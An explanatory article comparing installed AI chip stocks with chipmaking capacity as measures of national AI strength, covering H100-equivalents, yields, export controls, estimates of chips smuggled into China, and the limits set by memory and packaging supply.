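# Installed AI chips and chipmaking capacity as measures of national AI strength

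## What an AI chip is made of, and the two ways to measure a country's supply

Installed AI chips and chipmaking capacity are two measures of how much computing power a country can devote to artificial intelligence. The first is a count of the chips its government and companies already use. The second is an estimate of how much more computing power its factories could produce in a year. A country can score high on one and low on the other, so a government comparing itself with a rival has to decide which measure it means.

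An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. Both jobs require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best known AI chips are the graphics processors, or GPUs, of the US company Nvidia, such as its Hopper and Blackwell families. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, these chips are the most important physical input to AI. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

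The number of chips matters a good deal. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy think tank, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computing used to train new models came from using more chips. Better chips accounted for roughly 27%, and longer training runs for the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips. It reportedly used 25,000 of a newer type for GPT-4, and later planned a machine with 400,000 of an even newer type.

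A country with more chips can train bigger models and run more copies of them, and the same models can serve a bank, a laboratory or an army. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere see semiconductors and AI as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership. AI strength also depends on skilled people, data and electricity, but chips are easier to count than talent because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

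### From blank wafer to data centre

People use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon and the whole finished device. Here, "die" means the single piece of silicon, and "AI chip" means the finished package, which holds several dies.

Engineers at a chip designer like Nvidia spend a year or more turning a list of requirements into a blueprint of the circuit, then send the design files to a fabrication plant, or fab. Most designers own no fabs, and nearly all of them use the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its plants in Taiwan. Huawei is the main exception, because US rules restrict its access to TSMC.

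The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. In a process called lithography, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, which works like a stencil of the circuit. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material underneath the gaps. The fab repeats this cycle, with hundreds of steps in all, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors, and then adds metal wiring on top in much the same way. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

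The finished wafer usually goes to a different plant, where machines cut it into rectangular dies and test them. The dies that pass are used as logic dies, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Lithography limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large postage stamp.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep its logic dies supplied with data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, which fits a lot of memory into a small area. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce most of it. The stacks sit beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, so that thousands of very short connections can carry data between them. Joining these parts into one device is called advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell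 joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

Packaging can't start until the logic die has been made and the memory is in hand, so Epoch AI treats logic dies, HBM and packaging as three separate inputs, each with its own supply. Every finished chip needs all three, so total output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one.

After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, technicians mount the chips on circuit boards, then put the boards into servers and the servers into racks. One common Nvidia rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre not used for AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates fixed to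 the chips. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks, with a power supply and very large cooling equipment. A chip does no useful work until it is installed in one, so a country short of electricity can end up with expensive chips in a warehouse.

### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish stocks, which are amounts at a given date, from flows, which are amounts per period. A bank balance of $4,000 on 1 March is a stock, and a salary of $40,000 a year is a flow. It makes no sense to ask which is bigger, but one can ask how long the salary would take to double the balance.

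The chips that a state or its companies have in service on a given day are a stock, usually called the installed stock. Factory output is a flow. Production capacity is also a flow, but it measures the output that existing factories could reach in a year, whether or not they do.

A simple sum connects the two:

next year's stock = this year's stock + chips made at home + chips bought abroad − chips sold abroad − chips retired

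A country can rank high on one measure and low on the other because chips are traded internationally. A country with no advanced fabs can build up a large stock by importing chips, while one whose fabs run day and night can have a small stock if most of the chips go to foreign customers.

### The units

Adding up chips one by one would be misleading, because a new model may do many times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines the unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second at its peak. (Eight bits is a coarse way of storing a number, but it is good enough for much of AI and now widely used in it.) The conversion is

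H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

This comparison leaves out memory speed, communication between chips and software quality, all of which affect what a buyer gets. These omissions can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a newer index, from November 2026, that adds memory and communication between chips to raw arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when counted in 8-bit operations. The H100-equivalent is still the most practical common unit, but two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equal at every task.

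Fabs have a different unit, the wafer start, which is one disc entering the production line. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's fabs, measures a fab's capacity by the maximum number of wafers it can process in a month. This figure doesn't depend on the kind of chip, the size of the dies or how many of them work, so 50,000 wafer starts a month could mean AI processors or chips for washing machines. The OECD also converts all wafers into 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the same 12-inch plant can appear 2.25 times larger in the OECD's figures than in a table that counts actual wafers.

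Yield is the share of dies, or of packages, that work when finished. It depends heavily on size. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to catch one, and the share of good dies drops exponentially with area:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Two countries with identical wafer starts can produce very different numbers of working chips, because yield depends on die size. Suppose a fab leaves one defect in every ten square centimetres. About 45% of dies of eight square centimetres will work, against 67% of dies half that size. Ignoring waste at the rim, a 300 mm wafer has room for 88 of the large dies, of which about 40 work, or 176 of the small ones, of which about 118 work. Pairing the small dies gives 59 chips, each with as much silicon as one large die, which is nearly 50% more chips per wafer. Huawei seems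 to have chosen smaller dies for its Ascend 950, going from two of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

A node is a particular chip manufacturing process, usually identified by a number of nanometres. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. An advanced node packs transistors densely enough for a leading AI chip, which means roughly the 7-nanometre class and below. TSMC (2026) uses the same cutoff for its "advanced technologies". The number is best read as a label. The OECD calls feature size, even in the industry's own databases, "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a fab's chips are.

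### Export controls

Governments can try to limit a rival's stock of chips, its capacity to make them, or both. Their main tool is the export control, a rule that stops sellers from sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or customers without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licences. Some rules apply to a type of item sent anywhere in a given country, while others apply to particular buyers named on a blacklist called the Entity List. Since 2020 the rules have also applied to foreign factories that use US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

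A licence requirement does not always amount to a ban. Officials may presume they will refuse applications, or they may judge each one on its merits. Which approach they take can matter more than which items are on the list of those needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for certain chip sales to China but moved them from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

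Controls on finished chips, which the US has applied broadly to China since October 2022, slow the growth of the installed stock. Controls on lithography machines and other factory equipment target production capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, a December 2024 rule, was explicitly intended "to impair the capability to produce" advanced-node chips in countries of concern. It also placed new limits on high-bandwidth memory.

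A company can also rent chips located in another country, which US export controls did not cover until recently. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and China restricts exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need.

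### Two states with equal stocks

Two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, each have one million H100-equivalents of AI chips in service today. Northland's factories could make another million a year, while Southland's could make 100,000.

Suppose Northland and Southland each have one million AI chips installed, and Northland can make one million a year while Southland can make 100,000. The two are equal by installed stock, but Northland is ten times as strong by production capacity. If both run their factories at full capacity and neither trades or retires any chips, Northland will have two million after one year and Southland 1.1 million. After two years, Northland will have three million and Southland 1.2 million. Southland would need ten years to double its stock, which Northland does in one. It is therefore open to question whether the two should be called equals today.

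The answer matters to rivals who want to agree on a balance, because they have to specify what they are balancing. If Northland and Southland balance chips in service, the balance could be gone within a year of Northland deciding to build more, even if both sides reported every chip honestly. Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar problem, which they measure by breakout time, or how long a state would need to reach a given military threshold with the material and factories it already has.

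## Counting the AI chips already installed

Two countries that agreed to keep equal amounts of AI computing power would each want to check the other's figure. But every public figure is an estimate, because most chipmakers do not publish how many AI chips they sell and no public register shows where the chips went. Researchers base their estimates on chipmakers' financial accounts, customs records, or data centres they can identify from outside. One of these methods puts China's share of the world's AI computing power about twice as high as another does.

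### Makers' sales and accounts

The simplest method is to divide a company's income from AI chips by the price of a chip:

number of chips ≈ revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI counts AI chips for its sales database, which is difficult. AMD, for example, reports a single figure for everything it sells to data centres, which was $12.6 billion in 2024 and included ordinary server processors. The company also disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion of that. Its main AI chip that year, the MI300X, cost between $10,000 and $15,000, depending on the customer. If AMD had sold no other AI chips, $5 billion would be the revenue from 333,000 to 500,000 chips.

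Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google puts its own chips, called TPUs, in its own data centres, so Epoch AI starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, and estimates what Google pays for each chip. For Amazon, it estimates the total from the chips in two very large data centres. For Huawei, it has no revenue figures and relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

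The size of the error depends on the chipmaker. The sales table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Google's TPU v5e, the range for the same quarter is 185,000 to 443,000.

Accounts also record a chip's sale but not which country it ended up in. To get closer to a national figure, Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) gives its results up to the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71%. All mainland Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%,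 less than any one of the leading US companies.

### Customs records

Customs officers record goods as they cross a border, so their data show where goods go. This method suits AI chips unusually well because nearly all advanced ones go through packaging plants in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. A researcher can start with Taiwan's exports and trace them from there. Chips that China makes and uses at home don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of China's domestic production.

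Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026, reports that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. The US share is still rising, and was 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

The main problem with customs records is their broad product categories. World Trade Atlas, a site that analyses trade data, points out that the relevant codes do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Dollar figures also depend on both price and quantity, so a rise may mean more chips or more expensive ones.

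Two governments can also record very different amounts for the same trade, possibly because some traders lie. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that this gap fits a pattern of smuggling. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by sloppy paperwork.

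### Identified data centres

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide because it covers a lot of land and needs a large power supply, and owners often publicise their sites. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's own statements to track two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Together the campuses held about 750,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in June 2025 and about 1.3 million by January 2026. If 1.5 Trainium2 chips count as one H100, the January total is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents.

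This method comes closest to counting working chips, and it can be used to compare individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China and runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Adding up sites to get a national total is much less reliable. Researchers can count only the sites they have found, and they find more in countries where companies share information freely. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that used Epoch AI's data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The note also leaves China out of its chart of planned data centres for lack of information. Comparing the US and China by known data centres will probably overstate the US lead, and nobody outside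 China can say by how much.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 18%

According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips and about 10% of their total computing power. This implies that the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell to China under US export controls. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, which amounted to only about 144,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910B, another common chip in China, is equivalent to about a third of an H100. A treaty that limited each side to the same number of chips would therefore leave the side with better chips well ahead.

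The 10% figure, based on customs data, covers chips located in China, whoever owns them. The 5% figure covers chips that mainland Chinese customers have bought, wherever the chips are. The 5% figure also stops at the end of 2025, while the customs data run into 2026. That probably doesn't explain why the 10% figure is higher, because China's share of ownership had been falling.

Smuggling probably matters more. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. The customs figure may include some of them, because selling such chips is legal inside China and an importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese officials than from American ones. China's own records included the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, for example. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips to the 5% raises China's share to about 9%, which closes most of the gap.

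### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips have to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so the researchers estimated the total both from diversions and from sales.

The supply-side estimate adds up the cases of suspected chip diversion that prosecutors and journalists have made public. In the largest, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, through a front company. The next largest involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's inspection found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. All the cases together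 total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

The researchers then subtracted some from this total because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. They added much more for undetected smuggling, using a central guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. They based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

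At the buying end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The method builds on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added a little under a fifth of the total for buyers who bypass dealers. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

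The two estimates are close, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets depend on the same sort of investigative reporting. Epoch AI averaged simulated draws from the two estimates and acknowledges that this narrows the final range. If a mistake in the reporting pushed both estimates the same way, averaging would hide it, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

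Other researchers have reached lower totals that are still within Epoch AI's range. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, and CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Counted as individual chips rather than H100-equivalents, its central estimate is 466,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips named in documents and trade data, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

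To see what this does to China's total, one needs the legal stock. Epoch AI reports that the publicly alleged cases, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made at home. That puts the legal stock at about 1.2 million. The world total at the time was somewhere around 21 million. Google's 5 million, at roughly a quarter of the total, implies 20 million, while Epoch AI also puts the 660,000 smuggled chips at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies 22 million. The table uses 21 million, with all quantities in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

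| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled chips | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 million | 0% | 5–6% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 9% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

The high estimate of China's total is nearly double the low one. The difference, 1.3 million, is larger than the entire legal stock, which is also uncertain because it includes Huawei's output.

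### Chips that do not fit a national count

Rented chips are harder to assign to a country than smuggled ones, because the chips can be in one country and their users in another. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home. No chip entered China, so neither a customs count nor a smuggling estimate would include those chips. Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Licence applications under the US rule of November 2026 may give Washington a better record of such deals than outside researchers have.

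AI developers commonly rent their computing power. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so Epoch keeps a separate dataset of chip users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of identified systems, notes that a system's location does not necessarily show where its users are, because customers can use many of the machines from anywhere.

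Suppose a US company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chip counts toward Malaysia's total by location, the United States' by ownership and China's by use. Which count is best depends on its purpose. Counting by use is right for estimating what models China can train this year, but poor for estimating what China could still do in a crisis. The Malaysian government could shut the building, or the US government could order the company to close the developer's account, leaving the developer with only the models it had already copied elsewhere.

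Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between activities within a country's territory and those belonging to companies headquartered there. They stress that neither connection alone establishes government control. A private company may refuse its government's requests, or may need a court order or a new law before it complies.

Sales figures also include chips that have been bought but not switched on, because makers can record the revenue months before a chip does any work. When the stock is growing quickly, even a short delay makes a noticeable difference. The total computing power of all AI chips sold grew about 2.6-fold in a year. At that growth rate, if every chip entered service three months after being sold, the working stock would be about a fifth smaller than the stock sold. The error would be larger for a country that is short of electricity or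 finished data centres.

Retired chips can cause the opposite problem, because Epoch AI's totals are cumulative and still include chips that have failed or been scrapped. The effect is small for now. In 2022, Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, its leading chip at the time. They amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would have cut the world total at the end of 2025 by only about 1%. Retirement will matter more when growth slows, and it already matters more for a country that cannot easily buy replacements.

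### What the unit hides

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the newer index mentioned earlier, which measures how much work chips can do when running finished models better than H100-equivalents do. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Those two numbers imply that the chips added over the year can run 2.25 times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as the older chips. If the old stock is set at 1 on both scales, the world added 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of capacity to run agents. So if two countries each reported a million H100-equivalents, one that had bought all its chips in the past year could run more than twice as many agents as one with only older chips.

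Relying on chips' rated performance is another weak point, especially for China. Huawei has become the country's largest source of AI computing power by rated performance, but Epoch AI cautions that real performance may differ. Nobody has published an 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, so You et al. assume it is about twice the 16-bit rating.

### What a rival learns from the count

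Despite their flaws, the public figures are good enough to show which country is ahead. Even if smuggling was at the top of the estimated range, China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over half of what Google alone owned. No reasonable counting method reverses that order. A government can use these figures to judge whether a rival could train a much larger model this year, or run many more copies of one.

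The figures are not precise enough to enforce a close balance between the two countries. If they had agreed on a limit of 2 million each for the end of 2025, China might have been half a million under it or 800,000 over it, on the public evidence. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than researchers do, and inspectors could learn more still. US officials are also interested in location verification, meaning technical methods for checking where a chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses these methods as a way to catch smugglers with a researcher at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They could also make a national count more reliable, at least for the chips that used them.

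Even a perfect count of installed chips would not show what they are used for. A data centre can run a chatbot and do work for a weapons laboratory on the same day, and it looks the same in satellite images either way.

It would also go out of date quickly. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of the computing power at the end of that year comes from chips sold during it. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including the central estimate for smuggled chips.

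## Measuring the capacity to make AI chips: wafers, memory and packaging

A count of installed chips shows what a country can do today. To judge what it could add over the next year, analysts estimate how many AI chips its factories could make. The result depends heavily on which input they base the estimate on. Based on silicon wafers, China could make about 18 million AI chips in 2026, but based on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it could make only about 300,000.

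### From wafer starts to finished chips

Published figures for a country's wafer starts usually give nameplate capacity, the number of wafers its fabs could start each month if every line ran as designed. Only some of those wafers carry AI chips, because the same lines also make phone processors and networking chips. To estimate AI chip output from these figures, an analyst has to know or guess the share of wafers used for AI chips, the yield and the losses in packaging.

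Suppose a fab gives 5,000 wafer starts a month to an AI chip with two dies of 400 square millimetres each, about the size of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 950. A 300 mm wafer has the area for 176 such dies, but after waste at the rim only about 140 will be whole. If 35% of those work, each wafer provides 49 good dies, enough for roughly 25 chips:

5,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 25 chips per wafer = 1.5 million chips a year

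The 35% yield is the least certain number in this calculation. Most of Huawei's dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and outsiders can only guess at SMIC's yields. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a small die of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. By the earlier yield formula, this implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies.

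| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Whole dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 140 | 49 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

True yields may be higher than the table shows, because chipmakers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the broken part. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that typical logic yields at the most advanced nodes are 50% to 85%.

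One wafer can therefore provide 320 phone processors or enough dies for about 25 AI chips. This partly explains why SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to AI chips in 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged that phone processors made better business sense at SMIC's yields. They estimated SMIC's total advanced-node capacity at 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative.

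At 25 chips per wafer, 60,000 wafer starts a month would make 18 million AI chips a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026. Other Chinese companies design AI chips too, but even if they made twice as many as Huawei, the combined total would be 4.5 million, a quarter of that theoretical capacity.

Wafer starts look even worse as a measure for comparing countries. SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month is a rate of 540,000 a year. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 400,000 advanced wafers for their AI chips in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of world supply and the four companies' share of it. China could therefore have matched all four on wafers alone. But the American companies had enough memory for their chips, and their dies came from TSMC, whose newer processes fit more transistors into the same area.

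SMIC's phone-processor lines are an example of latent capacity, which a country could use to make AI chips but is using for something else. Patel and colleagues thought China could switch much of this capacity to AI chips without running out of phones, because the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi get their processors from TSMC. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which together could produce more than SMIC by 2026, according to some reports that Patel and colleagues cite. But the extra dies would be of little use without memory to package with them.

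### The scarcest input sets the limit

Since every AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, a year's output can't be larger than the smallest of these three numbers:

- chips from logic = working dies ÷ dies per chip
- chips from memory = working HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer

Some chips also fail during packaging, which usually wastes the good dies and memory in the package. Epoch AI assumes that the most mature version of TSMC's CoWoS method produces working packages 95% to 99% of the time. For Huawei's older chips it assumes 80%, which would cut the 1.5 million chips in the example above to 1.2 million.

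These limits can differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could supply dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese factories would make only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. If both figures were right, doubling SMIC's die output would not have added any finished chips, while a new memory factory would have added many.

American designers face the same rule at a much higher level of output. Epoch AI's data on chip components show which input was scarce and when, by comparing what the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used with what the world produced. (Most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so whether they count as American capacity is a separate question.)

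Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers much as it estimates chip sales, by dividing revenue by price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers at roughly $20,000 each, which implies 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis had estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, which give 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. It measures HBM in dollars because the memory maker Micron has put the whole market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

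In 2025, the AI chips of the four American companies used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM, 58.5% of the packaging and 7.4% of the logic. A separate Epoch AI calculation gives about 12% for logic and over 90% for packaging. The figures probably differ because the separate calculation uses a longer gap between making a die and selling the chip, and so compares 2025's chips with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers.

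AI designers could double their share of logic wafers, from 10% to 20%, if everyone else gave up about a ninth of theirs. That would be expensive but possible, since Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four companies' AI chips do. AI designers already use 90% of HBM, so they can't get much more unless memory makers produce more.

The scarcest input has already changed once, from packaging to HBM. At the turn of 2025, the four companies used 98% to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity so fast that their share fell to about 85%, even though they were using more of it. Their share of HBM was about two thirds throughout 2024 but reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips need far more memory. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while an H100 has 80.

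According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the memory shortage will probably last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI also expects advanced logic to become scarcer, because new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin are moving to the 3-nanometre process. A government that measured its rival's capacity by packaging in 2024 would therefore have needed to measure it by memory a year later, and may soon need to measure it by advanced logic.

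Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13% or 14%.

### China's shortage of memory

China's one large maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. HBM is made of DRAM dies, but CXMT has had almost no share of HBM because it uses nearly all its wafers for ordinary memory and finds HBM very hard to make.

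SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's production comes from Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*:

| End of year | All CXMT wafers per month | Wafers per month for HBM | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The forecast twentyfold increase in three years depends partly on politics. In mid-2026, ordinary memory was more profitable than CXMT's HBM, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits. CXMT's plans for the money from its stock-market listing didn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM, and their forecast includes that pressure. If the pressure is weaker or stronger than they assume, their number for 2028 could be far off even if every factory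 is on schedule.

In principle, CXMT could use the other 80% or more of its wafers for HBM. But switching a DRAM line to HBM is harder than switching a logic line from phone processors to AI chips, because HBM needs extra machines to drill connections through the dies and bond them in stacks. As of September 2025, CXMT had not installed the equipment to convert its ordinary lines, though Patel and colleagues thought it inevitably would.

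Stacking also adds a second chance of failure. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass their tests and about 70% of the stacks made from good dies work, for an overall yield of about 25%. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT's yield for the newer HBM3E was 20% to 30% in October 2026, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. SK Hynix therefore gets two to three times as much working memory from the same number of dies.

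CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E anyway. It has plenty of customers for ordinary memory, so it would be unlikely to throw away three quarters of its output unless HBM was very scarce in China. Reuters also reported that HBM bought through unofficial channels in China can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. This evidence of a memory shortage is useful because it doesn't depend on a model of wafers and yields.

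Epoch AI combined SemiAnalysis's wafer forecast with yield estimates to calculate how many Ascend 950DT AI chips with 96 gigabytes of memory Chinese-made HBM could support. Each chip has two logic dies and needs four stacks of eight memory dies, or 32 working memory dies. The median estimate for 2026 is 240,000 chips.

This figure is much lower than CXMT's year-end capacity would suggest, because that capacity was growing fast. CXMT was expected to reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and most memory from the later wafers would reach finished chips in 2027. Accounting for this timing reduced Epoch AI's estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

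The estimate also covers only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a Chinese memory maker that makes about a tenth as much. On those assumptions, all the HBM made in China in 2026 would be enough for about 310,000 chips of this kind.

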